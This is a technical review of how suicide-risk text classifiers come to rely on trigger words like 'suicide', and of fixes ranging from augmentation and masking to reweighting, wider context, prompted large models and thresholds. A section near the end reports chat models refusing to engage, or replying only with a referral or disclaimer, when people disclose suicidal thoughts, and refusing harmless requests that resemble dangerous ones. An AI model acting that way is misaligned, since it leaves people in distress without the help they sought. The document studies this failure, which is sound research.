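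In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) found that only 149,195 of the 262,276 records in one collection are original posts. The other 113,081 are copies in which a program replaced words with synonyms or deleted words at random. The records are labelled anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation, and the labels come mostly from forums.

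After a random split, 50.2% of the test records shared an original post with at least one training record. A standard search for near-duplicates flagged 29.1% of the test set, but 30% of the remaining records were still linked to the training data. Boulila and colleagues had to infer each copy's original from its wording, so individual links may be wrong, but almost every copy closely resembled an original with the same label.

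The overlap differed greatly between classes:

| Class | Original posts | Altered copies | Test records linked to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 5,210 | 34,790 | 99.5% |
| Depression | 16,209 | 43,791 | 94.7% |
| Schizophrenia | 500 | 34,500 | 100% |
| Suicidal ideation | 127,276 | 0 | 0% |

Scores for suicidal ideation were the least affected, because nobody had augmented that class. If a developer augmented rare disclosures in the same way, the problem would affect the scores that matter most.

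Boulila and colleagues also describe a study in which Hammad and Rababah found that cutting posts into segments and repeating examples from rare classes before the split could cause such overlap, by putting pieces of the same post on both sides. When Hammad and Rababah split the original posts first and repeated examples only in the training set, macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67.

The remedy is to split the original posts before creating any copies and to augment only the training part. Both posts in a minimal pair should also stay on the same side of the split, since a disclosure and its rewritten version share most of their words. The test set should contain only real posts, apart from a separate suite of hand-written pairs.

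Augmentation can still help under these rules. After Boulila and colleagues properly separated the training and test sets, a word-frequency model reached a macro-F1 of 0.489 when trained on original posts alone and 0.748 when the altered copies were added. Most of the improvement came from the schizophrenia class, where F1 rose from 0.06 to 0.68, although the test set had only 75 posts in that class.

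The collection also illustrates the risk of augmenting only some classes. In the corrected training set, about 84% of the records without a suicidal label are altered copies, while none of the suicidal ones are. A network could therefore learn that missing words and odd synonyms mean "not suicidal". This would not show up on a test set of original posts, but the classifier might miss disclosures from people who write in fragments or in a second language. Applying the same alterations to every class removes the clue.

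### Hiding words during training

Developers can also mask words during training so that the network has to rely on the words around them. But if a developer replaces every "suicide" with the same placeholder and masks nothing else, the network can use the placeholder exactly as it used the word. To prevent this, the developer has to mask other words as well, at similar rates in both classes.

*Comparing Selective Masking Methods for Depression Detection in Social Media* (Pananookooln, Akaranee and Silpasuwanchai, 2023) tested seven ways of choosing which words to hide. Its six datasets came from Reddit. Each combined the same 192 users who had reported a diagnosis of depression with between one and ten times as many control users.

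The seven methods hid:

- random words
- words from a list of 112 terms related to depression
- words that were more frequent in one class than in the other, according to a log-odds ratio
- words with a high TF-IDF weight in one class
- words with high total attention scores across the dataset, which reflect how much the network draws on a token
- words with the highest attention scores in each individual text
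- words that a separate network judged important for the label.

They used each method in two ways. In one, they first trained BERT to predict the hidden words in a larger collection of posts, without using the labels, and then fine-tuned it as usual. The table shows this version's average F1 over the six datasets.

| Choice of hidden words | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No extra training (plain BERT) | 61.87 |
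| Random | 60.74 |
| Depression word list | 61.11 |
| TF-IDF | 61.22 |
| Log-odds ratio | 61.49 |
| Separate network | 62.27 |
| Attention in each text | 63.14 |
| Total attention | 65.25 |

The best method scored 3.4 points higher than plain BERT. The gain was larger with ten controls per diagnosed user (56.2 against 52.2) than with equal numbers of controls and diagnosed users (79.3 against 78.1).

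Pananookooln and colleagues suggest that selective masking reduces reliance on depression keywords, but their results support this only weakly. Masking words from a depression list, the most direct way to hide keywords, did slightly worse than plain BERT. Choosing words by total attention did best, although it hid relatively few words about emotions or health. Only 3% of the words it hid concerned emotions, compared with 25% of those on the depression list. It hid more word fragments and more words about work and leisure, so BERT may simply have become better at processing Reddit posts.

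The data were also unsuitable for measuring keyword reliance because the original dataset already excluded diagnosed users' posts that named a mental disorder or came from a mental-health forum. A tenth of 192 users is about 19, so each test set had very few diagnosed people, and all the experiments used one random seed. A difference of three points could easily change with another split.

In the other version, BERT learned to guess the hidden words during fine-tuning. This version, which Moon and colleagues had proposed in 2021, combines three losses:

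total loss = classification loss + 0.001 × reconstruction loss + 0.001 × keyword-only loss

The reconstruction loss is high when the network predicts the hidden keywords poorly. For the keyword-only loss, the program hides everything except the keywords and penalises any confident prediction, so in a yes-or-no task the network should give a probability close to 0.5. This addresses the keyword shortcut directly, because it trains the network not to classify a text from its keywords alone.

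However, all seven ways of choosing words had averages below plain BERT's with this method, between 58.4 and 59.5. Pananookooln and colleagues think they may have hidden too much. They used about 3,000 keywords and hid each with probability 0.9, whereas Moon and colleagues used 20 keywords and a probability of 0.5. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these settings than against the method.

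### What masking loses

Hiding a word removes any real evidence it carries. In the invented dataset with 300 hard negatives, "suicide" appears in 60% of positives and 30% of negatives, so its presence doubles the odds that a post is positive. Suppose the rest of a positive post gives a probability of 0.40, or odds of 0.67. Including the word raises the odds to 1.33 and the probability to 0.57, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the post with the word visible but miss it with the word hidden.

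Masking can also leave a training text that no longer fits its label. If masking hides "suicide" in "I think about suicide most nights now" and the label stays positive, the network has to learn that thinking about anything most nights is a warning sign, which could cause new false alarms.

Boulila and colleagues hid condition names such as "anxiety", "schizophrenia" and "suicidal" in test posts without retraining their classifier, which averages the predictions of three transformers. Macro-F1 fell from 0.844 to 0.753. F1 for schizophrenia fell from 0.764 to 0.537, but F1 for suicidal ideation barely changed, from 0.969 to 0.965.

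This suggests that the classifier does not need the word "suicidal" to recognise most posts from suicide forums. However, 85% of the test posts belong to this class, so labelling every post suicidal would give an F1 of 0.92 for the class. Other phrases, such as "want to die", may also have remained visible. The classifier was not trained on masked posts, so some of the drop for other classes may come from the damaged text. On posts that naturally contained no condition name, macro-F1 was 0.792.

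A reasonable compromise is to mask trigger words in only some of the training texts, along with a random selection of other words, and to mask nothing when the classifier is in use. The network then learns from texts both with and without the trigger words.

### Balancing four groups

Reweighting leaves the texts as they are and changes how much each one counts in training. The developer divides them into four groups according to whether they contain the trigger word and whether their label is positive. To give every group the same total weight, each post receives

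weight = number of posts / (4 × number of posts in its group)

The table applies this to the invented dataset before and after the developer adds hard negatives.

| Group | Posts before | Weight | Posts after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "suicide" | 600 | 0.83 | 600 | 0.83 |
| Negative, with "suicide" | 10 | 50 | 300 | 1.67 |
| Positive, without it | 400 | 1.25 | 400 | 1.25 |
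| Negative, without it | 990 | 0.51 | 700 | 0.71 |

With these weights, positive and negative posts have equal total weight, both among posts containing "suicide" and among posts without it, so the word alone no longer predicts the label. But ten posts now carry a quarter of the total weight, and the network may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. Reweighting therefore can't replace missing hard negatives.

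A related method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), concentrates on the group with the highest average loss:

minimise over the model's parameters: max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

Each L is the average loss in one group. Training improves whichever group is currently doing worst, so good results on ordinary negatives can't compensate for bad results on denials.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) replaces only the output layer. The developer fine-tunes the transformer in the usual way, freezes it, and fits a new logistic regression to its vectors using equal numbers of texts from each group. This can work if the vectors already differ between jokes and disclosures but the old output layer made little use of the difference. DFR is quick, but it also needs counterexamples. If only ten negatives contain the word, a balanced sample of the four groups has just 40 posts for fitting 769 parameters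 (one for each of the 768 numbers in BERT's vector, plus a constant). With 300 such negatives, the sample can have 1,200 posts.

A product of experts uses a second, deliberately simple model that sees only the suspected shortcut. During training, the developer adds the logits of the two models:

z = z(main model) + z(shortcut model)

In the original invented dataset, the shortcut model outputs about 4.1 for every post that contains "suicide". This output already fits the 600 positives, so training does little to make the main model learn the word. The main model's large gradients come mainly from the ten exceptions. The developer then discards the shortcut model and uses only the main one. As with masking, the drawback is that a disclosure no longer gets any of the points that the word added.

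### What reweighting achieved in other tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava tested these repairs using patterns their system UNMASK had found and checked by editing texts. Each pattern is a line of code, so a program can sort training texts into groups without human annotation. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. HANS is McCoy and colleagues' set of inference sentences, in which the word-overlap rule often fails. The other columns show accuracy on CivilComments, a set of online comments, for the lowest-scoring of 16 groups, each combining one of eight identities with one of two labels.

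| Training method | BERT on HANS | BERT, worst comment group | RoBERTa, worst comment group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.4 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| DFR | no gain | 71.8 | 72.1 |

The product of experts with group weights gave the 12.58-point gain on HANS. The final accuracy varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. RoBERTa, which had made fewer of these errors to begin with, gained about 4 points.

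DFR worked best on the comments. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% using DFR with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic groups did at least as well. BERT's average accuracy over all comments fell slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0%.

No method was best at both tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava think DFR failed on inference because a new output layer cannot correct grammatical patterns spread across three labels. A suicide classifier might both confuse "my suicidal thoughts" with "his suicidal thoughts", which resembles the errors on HANS, and flag every bereavement post, which is more like flagging comments that mention a religion. A developer therefore has good reason to try more than one method.

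Reducing false alarms can also increase misses. On the comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared a product of experts that used UNMASK's patterns with one that used a simple list of words associated with the labels. For all eight identities, the version with UNMASK's patterns was more accurate on non-toxic comments but less accurate on toxic ones. In a suicide classifier, a similar tradeoff would mean fewer flagged jokes but more missed disclosures, so the developer needs to see the accuracy for each of the four groups, not just the average.

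Removing the pattern from the network altogether was worse. LEACE, which erases the directions in the internal vectors that show whether a pattern is present, lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary inference examples by about 15 points. Grammar and meaning probably share some of those directions, as the word "suicide" and real distress would in a suicide classifier.

These methods also don't help when a model doesn't rely on the shortcut. Applying DFR to the film-review patterns that BERT did not rely on barely changed its accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%, so it is worth testing whether a model depends on a word before trying to remove that dependence.

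Ravuru and Srivastava did not try these methods on suicide-related text. Doing so would be simpler in one respect, because a developer who already suspects the word "suicide" can form the four groups with a text search. The labels would be the difficult part, because reweighting with forum labels would teach the classifier to flag denials posted in r/SuicideWatch.

### Adding word counts to a transformer

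Some developers do the opposite and give the classifier more lexical information. A hybrid of RoBERTa and TF-IDF, for example, can join the transformer's summary vector h to a list t of word weights before the output layer:

z = w · h + v · t + constant

This gives "suicide" its own entry in v. The word's contribution depends on how often it occurs, but not on whether the author is joking, denying or quoting. If t recorded only whether "suicide" is present, and the model used nothing else, the entry fitted to the original invented dataset would be the log odds ratio, ln 148.5 = 5.0. Adding the 290 hard negatives would lower it to about 1.3.

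Word counts can still be useful because they cover all of a long text, including any part that BERT cuts off, and can pick up rare slang that the transformer handles badly. But a higher score for a hybrid of the two may only mean that the labels correlate with vocabulary. Hassan found that adding lexical features to style features hurt performance on human labels. A developer should compare the hybrid with the plain transformer on hard negatives and on disclosures that lack the keyword before accepting it.

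### Choosing a repair

None of the repairs has evidence rated strong in the table, because that rating requires a study that measured the fault on suicide-related text before and after the repair.

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Data needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives | False alarms on texts with the word | Hand-labelled denials, jokes, news and similar texts, preferably hundreds | Moderate: large gains in language inference, but only indirect evidence on suicide-related text |
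| Positives without the word | Missed indirect disclosures | Real or generated disclosures, with negatives from the same source | Weak: the generated set was built for testing, not training |
| Counterfactual rewriting | Ignoring speaker, negation or time | Varied edits that people have checked | Limited: an established method in other language tasks |
| Synthetic posts on neglected topics | Missed disclosures on unfamiliar topics | Generated posts with both labels, plus some real posts | Limited: Ghanadian and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy on real posts and did not measure keyword reliance |
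| Selective masking | Reliance on a few words | A large collection of unlabelled posts from the same platform | Weak: 3.4 points at best for depression, with about 19 diagnosed users in each test set |
| Group weights, product of experts or DFR | Low accuracy where word and label disagree | Correctly labelled texts in all four groups | Moderate: Ravuru and Srivastava found gains of about 13 points with BERT in two other tasks |
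| Added word counts | Rare terms and long texts, not the shortcut | No extra texts | Mixed: can increase dependence on vocabulary |

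## Giving the model more context, or using a large language model

Besides changing the training examples, a developer can show the model more of the conversation or switch to a much larger model. Both can reduce the errors that keyword shortcuts cause, particularly on sentences about someone other than the writer, but neither has eliminated them in published tests. Sending a larger model only the posts that the classifier labels with low confidence can miss errors, because a classifier with a shortcut often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers.

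### Single messages and longer stretches of conversation

In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) studied private Instagram conversations that people aged 13 to 21 had donated to research. Earlier annotators had found 1,224 conversations that touched on suicide or self-harm and split them by topic into 2,019 shorter stretches. They labelled each stretch "self" for personal disclosures, "other" for other people's experiences, or "hyperbole" for jokes and exaggeration.

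Qadir and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, first on single messages and then on stretches of 15 to 20 messages. Accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.91.

| Category | Precision, single | Precision, stretch | Recall, single | Recall, stretch | F1, single | F1, stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Other | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
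| Hyperbole | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Context helped most with texts about other people. It helped less with personal disclosures, and the model still missed 21% of them.

A keyword shortcut does not explain most of the errors on single messages. The paper lists 83 of these errors. In 39 the model took a disclosure for hyperbole, and in 15 it took hyperbole for a disclosure. It had apparently learned that young people usually use trigger words jokingly. The paper's text and one of its tables differ on whether the largest category, with 1,262 stretches, is "self" or "hyperbole", but the recalls are consistent with the reported accuracy only if it is "hyperbole". In that case, about 62% of the stretches were jokes or exaggeration, and a trigger word could easily become evidence against a disclosure.

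If the model made only those 83 errors, the test set had about 750 texts, and the two-point gain is about 15 texts. The researchers also added altered copies of texts to the dataset, and the paper does not make clear whether they did this before splitting it. If they did, versions of the same text could be in both the training and test sets, which would raise both scores.

The labelling also gives an advantage to models that read longer stretches. Each message is assigned the category of the stretch it came from, so the single-message model had to match a judgement that the annotators made after reading the whole conversation. Some of these messages don't contain enough information for any model to classify them correctly on their own.

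In another experiment in the paper, a version of DistilBERT was 99% accurate at recognising the topic alone, separating messages about suicide or self-harm, including jokes, from all other messages. When the researchers removed the keywords, accuracy fell to 88% and precision from 0.99 to 0.80, while recall fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. The original accuracy therefore depended a good deal on vocabulary. The error rate rose from 1% to 12%, although the researchers describe the result as maintaining a high level of accuracy.

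### What the surrounding text can settle

Three examples from the Instagram study show how context changes how a message is read. In the first, a participant wrote about wanting to kill themselves, and the model classified this as hyperbole until it was also given a friend's message pleading with them not to. In the second, a friend asked whether the participant had just "cut", but the laughter in the message and a later explanation that a red stain was food showed that nobody had self-harmed. In the third, a participant wrote that suicide is not the answer. The model classified this as a personal disclosure, but the rest of the exchange was about the death of someone the other person knew.

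The table gives invented examples of the questions that surrounding text can answer.

| Message | What the surrounding text shows | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| "She said she wants to die." | The friends are discussing a character in a series | Is this about a real person? |
| "I can't do this any more." | The author has just failed the same game level five times | What does "this" refer to? |
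| "I felt suicidal every day." | The author is describing life before treatment | Is it happening now? |
| "lol I'm going to kill myself" | The author has written about feeling worthless all week | Is the joke only a joke? |

The last example shows why context should be able to raise a score as well as lower it. No amount of text will resolve every ambiguity. For example, even the author's friends may not be able to tell whether a remark is serious.

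A longer text also gives a keyword shortcut more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose 1% of harmless messages contain the word "suicide". A keyword rule would wrongly flag 1% of single harmless messages, but 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) of stretches of 20 harmless messages, assuming the messages are independent. In real conversations, uses of the word cluster together, so the true figure would be lower. The word may also come from someone other than the person being assessed, as in the supportive thread that Menta misclassified, so the input should mark who wrote each message.

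More text doesn't help every class equally. In *Beyond Risk Prediction* (2026), a version of a risk classifier with additional context had higher overall F1 scores and found more of the posts labelled Attempt, but fewer of those labelled Behavior.

### Posting history and other people's posts

Context can also include what a person wrote earlier and what the people around them write. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* studied 500 Reddit users who had posted in r/SuicideWatch and 500 who had never taken part in a mental-health forum. The task was to predict which group a user belonged to. For the first group, the study used posts written before the user's first r/SuicideWatch post, few of which mentioned suicide openly.

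The researchers built a network of who had commented on whose posts and picked each user's ten "top neighbours", the most central people around that user. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on different combinations of text.

| Text the model read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's posts | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| User's posts and comments | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
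| User's posts and comments, and replies to them | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Neighbours' posts only | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| User's posts and neighbours' posts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All of these | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 10% over the other versions. Adding neighbours' posts raised F1 by six points over using the user's posts alone, which is the more useful comparison.

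Using everything gave the worst result. The researchers think that comments and replies diluted the useful signals. The model's input was also limited to 512 tokens, so the additional text may have displaced more informative text.

It is less clear what the neighbours' posts contributed. About 24% of the posts by neighbours of the r/SuicideWatch users were about mental health and life struggles, compared with 12% for neighbours of the other users. The researchers did not filter neighbours by topic, so the model may have learned to recognise people who use mental-health forums. That would help predict who will post in r/SuicideWatch, but it is a topical cue, and it might lead the model to wrongly flag someone who only supports others there. The two groups' posts also came from different points in time: the last ones before a disclosure for one group, and each user's first ten for the other.

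Adding context and reducing a model's reliance on vocabulary are separate fixes, and researchers can compare them. *Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning for Suicide Ideation Detection Through Online Conversations* (2026) presents a system that reads a post together with its tree of replies, and compares it with baselines that include a language model adjusted to rely less on 18 psychological categories of words.

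### Fine-tuned and prompted models in 2024

Large language models such as GPT-4o can classify a post from written instructions, without fine-tuning on a dataset that might teach them a shortcut.

Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk (2024) compared the two approaches for a competition in *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*. They had 500 Reddit posts labelled as indicator, ideation, behavior or attempt. The organisers scored their models on 100 other posts using weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size.

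| Model | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 64.8 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned, best combination of several models | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with 100 or 500 examples | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, combination of three models | 74.8 |

Prompted GPT-4o did worst, even though it wrote out its reasoning first, and increasing the number of examples from 100 to 500 made no difference. Fine-tuning the same model raised its score by about 15 points. The gap between fine-tuned GPT-4o and DeBERTa-large is too small to interpret, because with 100 test posts the 95% interval around a score of 75 extends eight or nine points either way. Pokrywka and colleagues had also chosen the DeBERTa combination by its score on those same posts. On the final test set, their fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 75.5 and came second of 13 teams.

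The prompt named the four classes but did not define them. In this dataset, "attempt" means the author mentions a past attempt, and "indicator" means the post says nothing explicit about suicide, which few readers would guess from the names. Fine-tuning therefore probably helped GPT-4o partly by teaching it the labelling rules. The experiment shows that labelled examples are valuable, but it does not show whether GPT-4o depended on trigger words before or after fine-tuning.

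### Newer models and a word-frequency baseline

Krishnan and colleagues gave newer models a prompt that does define the classes. Their psychiatrist wrote the prompt, which tells the model to distinguish, among other things, the poster's own risk from concern about someone else. The table shows some results on the 516 r/SuicideWatch posts. The last column is the F1 for separating the two upper levels, Behavior and Attempt, from the two lower ones. The first row is calculated from the class sizes.

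| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1, upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every post Attempt | 0.411 | 0.146 | 0.787 |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.858 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 0.516 | 0.505 | 0.789 |
| Claude Fable 5, prompted | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.836 |

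The prompted models had the best macro-F1, largely because they handled the lower levels better. The Indicator level includes worry about others, offers of help and general remarks about suicide. Haiku's F1 on this level was 0.79, compared with about 0.41 for the moderation service. These posts are hard negatives for a classifier that assesses the author's own risk, so this result is the most direct evidence that a prompted model can avoid some of the errors caused by a keyword shortcut.

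Haiku is a smaller model than Fable 5 and cost about a seventh as much per post, but it agreed with the psychiatrist more often, so this result isn't evidence that a larger model is the remedy. The psychiatrist also wrote the labels and the prompt. Krishnan and colleagues did not test the same models with a prompt that left the levels undefined, so their results don't show how much of the advantage came from the definitions.

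The word-frequency model had higher accuracy than every prompted model except Haiku, partly because it never predicted Ideation, the smallest class. That omission lowers macro-F1 but hardly affects accuracy. The model also separated the upper from the lower levels about as well as the moderation service, so vocabulary was enough for this coarse distinction in these posts. Two of the prompted models in the table did no better on it than a rule that puts every post in the top level.

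Krishnan and colleagues also tested the models on 405 single sentences written by clinicians, some of them unrelated to self-harm. The moderation service's F1 for the upper levels fell from 0.86 to between 0.40 and 0.43, because it rated too many low-risk statements as severe. On a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, the prompted models' agreement with the clinicians was 0.80 to 0.90, compared with about 0.40 for the moderation service.

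Asking a model to reason before answering did not help consistently. It lowered Haiku's macro-F1 on the Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435 but raised its accuracy on the clinicians' sentences from 0.721 to 0.765.

A study by Kalinich and others, summarised by Krishnan and colleagues, supports a larger role for model size. It compared 127 open-weight models, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that included detecting suicidal ideation in synthetic texts. Newer and larger models did better, but versions tuned for mental health, medicine or safety did not reliably outperform the models they were based on. Size may matter mostly until a model is large enough to follow the instructions.

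Figurative language is still difficult. Gemini 3 Pro, with a few examples in its prompt, was the best model at grading the severity of the suicide-related memes in *FigSIM*, and its F1 was between 68% and 72% for each of the three levels.

### DeepSuiMind and indirect disclosures

Large models ought to have an advantage when people express suicidal thoughts without the usual words. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* introduced DeepSuiMind, the set of about 1,308 generated texts mentioned earlier, to test this. The texts are based on a psychological test that measures how quickly people associate themselves with words for life or death. The researchers turned these associations into patterns of writing, such as a narrator who feels cut off from everyday pleasures. They assumed that suicidal people write this way.

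The researchers gave the texts to eight language models as if a user had written them. The models received a general instruction and, in one of the two conditions, a warning that the user might be suicidal. GPT-4 then rated the replies for qualities such as sensitivity and practical help. The paper concludes that the models had serious difficulty recognising and responding to implicit ideation.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* reports much better results for some models on a version with 1,605 texts. The models were asked directly whether a text was suicidal. That question already raises the possibility of suicide, which a model in an ordinary chat has to detect without that cue, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

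The researchers wrote three prompts. One told the model to flag anything doubtful, another to be conservative, and the third to judge as a balanced expert. The table compares some of the results in percent. The Reddit posts are from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers.

| Model | Recall, Reddit | F1, Reddit | Recall, DeepSuiMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 96.7 | 97.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5, flag if in doubt | 99.98 | 71.0 | 99.0 |
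| GPT-5, conservative | 89.9 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5, balanced expert | 84.8 | 85.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, conservative | 93.4 | 93.2 | 97.5 |

GPT-5's recall on DeepSuiMind ranged from 52% to 99% depending on the prompt. DeepSuiMind has no negatives, so it doesn't measure false positives. With the prompt that reached 99%, GPT-5's precision on Reddit was only about 0.55, which means that it flagged roughly 82% of the posts from r/teenagers.

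BERT's lead on Reddit calls for similar caution, because BERT was trained on the forum labels and the prompted models were not. Crowd workers judged a fifth of the r/SuicideWatch posts in the Robin sample not to be suicidal. A model that correctly classifies such posts as non-suicidal loses recall when posts are labelled by forum.

### Letting a small model settle the confident cases

Large models cost more per post, so some systems use them only for difficult posts. The two-stage system accepts BERT's answer if a post is short and BERT's probability is close enough to 0 or 1, and sends all other posts to a large model. It accepted BERT's answer for 15,681 of the 23,200 Reddit test posts (68%).

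The second stage has two versions. In one, a large language model classifies the post with each of the three prompts, and the system takes the majority label, with BERT breaking ties. In the other, a language model answers fixed questions about the post, such as whether it mentions a plan or uses a metaphor. Simple classifiers then turn those answers into probabilities, which the system combines with BERT's, giving BERT's half the total weight.

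On the Reddit posts that reached the second stage, BERT alone had an F1 of 97.2%. The version in which the language model voted had an F1 of 96.6%, and the version with set questions had 97.4%. Both versions flagged more than 99% of the DeepSuiMind texts. However, the design sent all of these texts to the second stage, so the test couldn't show whether BERT would have confidently labelled some of the indirect disclosures as non-suicidal.

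This matters because a model's confidence comes from the same training as its errors. The table uses the invented shortcut classifier from the beginning, in which "suicide" adds 7 points to a starting logit of −3. Suppose the system accepts any prediction with a probability of at least 0.90 or at most 0.10.

| Text | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| News report with the word | 0.98 | BERT flags it, and the second stage never sees it |
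| Denial with the word | 0.95 | BERT flags it, and the second stage never sees it |
| Disclosure without the word, with a phrase BERT partly recognises | 0.12 | The second stage decides |
| Disclosure with no cue that BERT recognises | 0.05 | BERT clears it, and the second stage never sees it |

The larger model could classify the first two texts correctly, but it never receives them. It can correct the error on the third. The fourth is the most serious case because the system missed a disclosure with high confidence.

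In the Reddit test, BERT's F1 was 98.6% on the posts it classified without the second stage, which implies about 160 errors that the second stage could not correct. Only 13% of the negatives, which came from r/teenagers, reached the second stage, compared with 52% of the r/SuicideWatch posts, so BERT alone classified most of the negatives. r/teenagers has few jokes, denials or news reports about suicide, so the error rate would probably be higher on a platform where these are common.

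Other multi-step systems have the same weakness. The system in *Beyond Risk Prediction* searches for passages that support its risk label, but skips this step for posts it has labelled Indicator. If that label is wrong, the system also misses evidence that might have corrected it.

As a simple precaution, the developer can send every post with a trigger word to the second stage, whatever probability BERT gives it. In the invented test set of 1,000 posts, that would be 210 posts. This addresses confident false alarms but not confident misses. The developer should therefore also send a random sample of the posts that BERT clears, and have people read those on which the two models disagree. The second model needs to pass the minimal-pair tests too, or it may repeat BERT's mistakes.

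### Looking inside a large model

A model's internal vectors may contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) describes a suicide risk system built on a model with 27 billion parameters. For some of the outputs, a simple linear classifier trained on vectors from one of the model's layers generalised better than the model's own answer. The paper concludes that the information is accessible in those vectors, but does not conclude that the model uses it to judge risk.

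Before interpreting such a result, researchers should check that the linear classifier beats a lexical baseline, such as a word-frequency model trained on the same posts and labels. Internal vectors contain a lot of information about vocabulary, so a linear classifier can rely on the presence of the word "suicide" as easily as on information about who is suicidal.

The word-frequency model's results on the 516 posts suggest that this requirement is hard to meet. It is better to apply it to a set of minimal pairs that all contain the trigger word, because a baseline that uses only single words has few other cues for telling them apart. The developer should keep each type of edit, such as changing "my" to "his", in either the training set or the test set, but not both. Otherwise the baseline can learn that "his" marks a negative.

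### Chat models that refuse to engage

A chat model that reacts too strongly to certain words may refuse to answer instead of raising a false alarm. Röttger and colleagues highlighted such refusals in 2024 with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. An invented example of such a request is "How do I kill a frozen program?"

Refusing to engage with somebody who discloses suicidal thoughts can itself be a failure. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts from r/SuicideWatch and two other collections of social media posts about self-harm. In the baseline condition, the models received only the post, without a label or guidance on how to respond. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each reply engaged with what the person had written. Replies that consisted only of a referral, a disclaimer or generic text counted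 as refusals, but an engaged reply that also gave a helpline number did not.

Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the collection, compared with 9.5% to 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.3% to 7.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The other five models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, mostly had rates near zero. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since one of those five, MedGemma-1.5-4B, has about half as many parameters as the Llama model. The refusal rates include referrals, disclaimers and generic replies. Phi-4-mini explicitly declined to respond to only 9.2% of the r/SuicideWatch posts.

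These rates show how often models fail to engage, but not whether particular words cause this. A model might refuse because it has correctly recognised a crisis and its training discourages it from discussing one. Paraphrase pairs could help distinguish these explanations. If a model refuses "I've been feeling suicidal" but engages with "I've been wishing I were dead", the word "suicidal" probably matters. If it refuses both, a harmless request such as "Help me write a speech for our suicide prevention week" would show whether it avoids the whole subject or only people in distress.

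## Setting the threshold and handling alerts in use

A classifier that does well on a balanced test set can still raise mostly false alarms in use, because very few everyday messages express suicidal thoughts. Changing the threshold alters the number of false alarms, but it doesn't help the classifier tell a joke from a disclosure. How many false alarms a service can accept depends on what happens after an alert.

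### How a 2% error rate becomes 20,000 false alarms

Suppose a service scans one million messages, of which 1 in 1,000 expresses suicidal ideation. Its classifier flags 90% of those messages (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the others (its false-positive rate).

| Messages | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Negative | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
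| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900/20,880, or 4.3%, so there are about 22 false alarms for every correct alert. For half the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%. The general formula, where b is the base rate (the share of all messages that are positive), is

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

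The base rate in this example is realistic, and perhaps too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to its chatbot contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. At that rate, the classifier in the example would have a precision of only 2.2%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It doesn't report the precision or recall of the detector behind its estimate. Even a low false-positive rate can distort such an estimate. If a detector flagged 0.05% of all messages but wrongly flagged 0.02% of the harmless ones, about 40% of its flags would be false.

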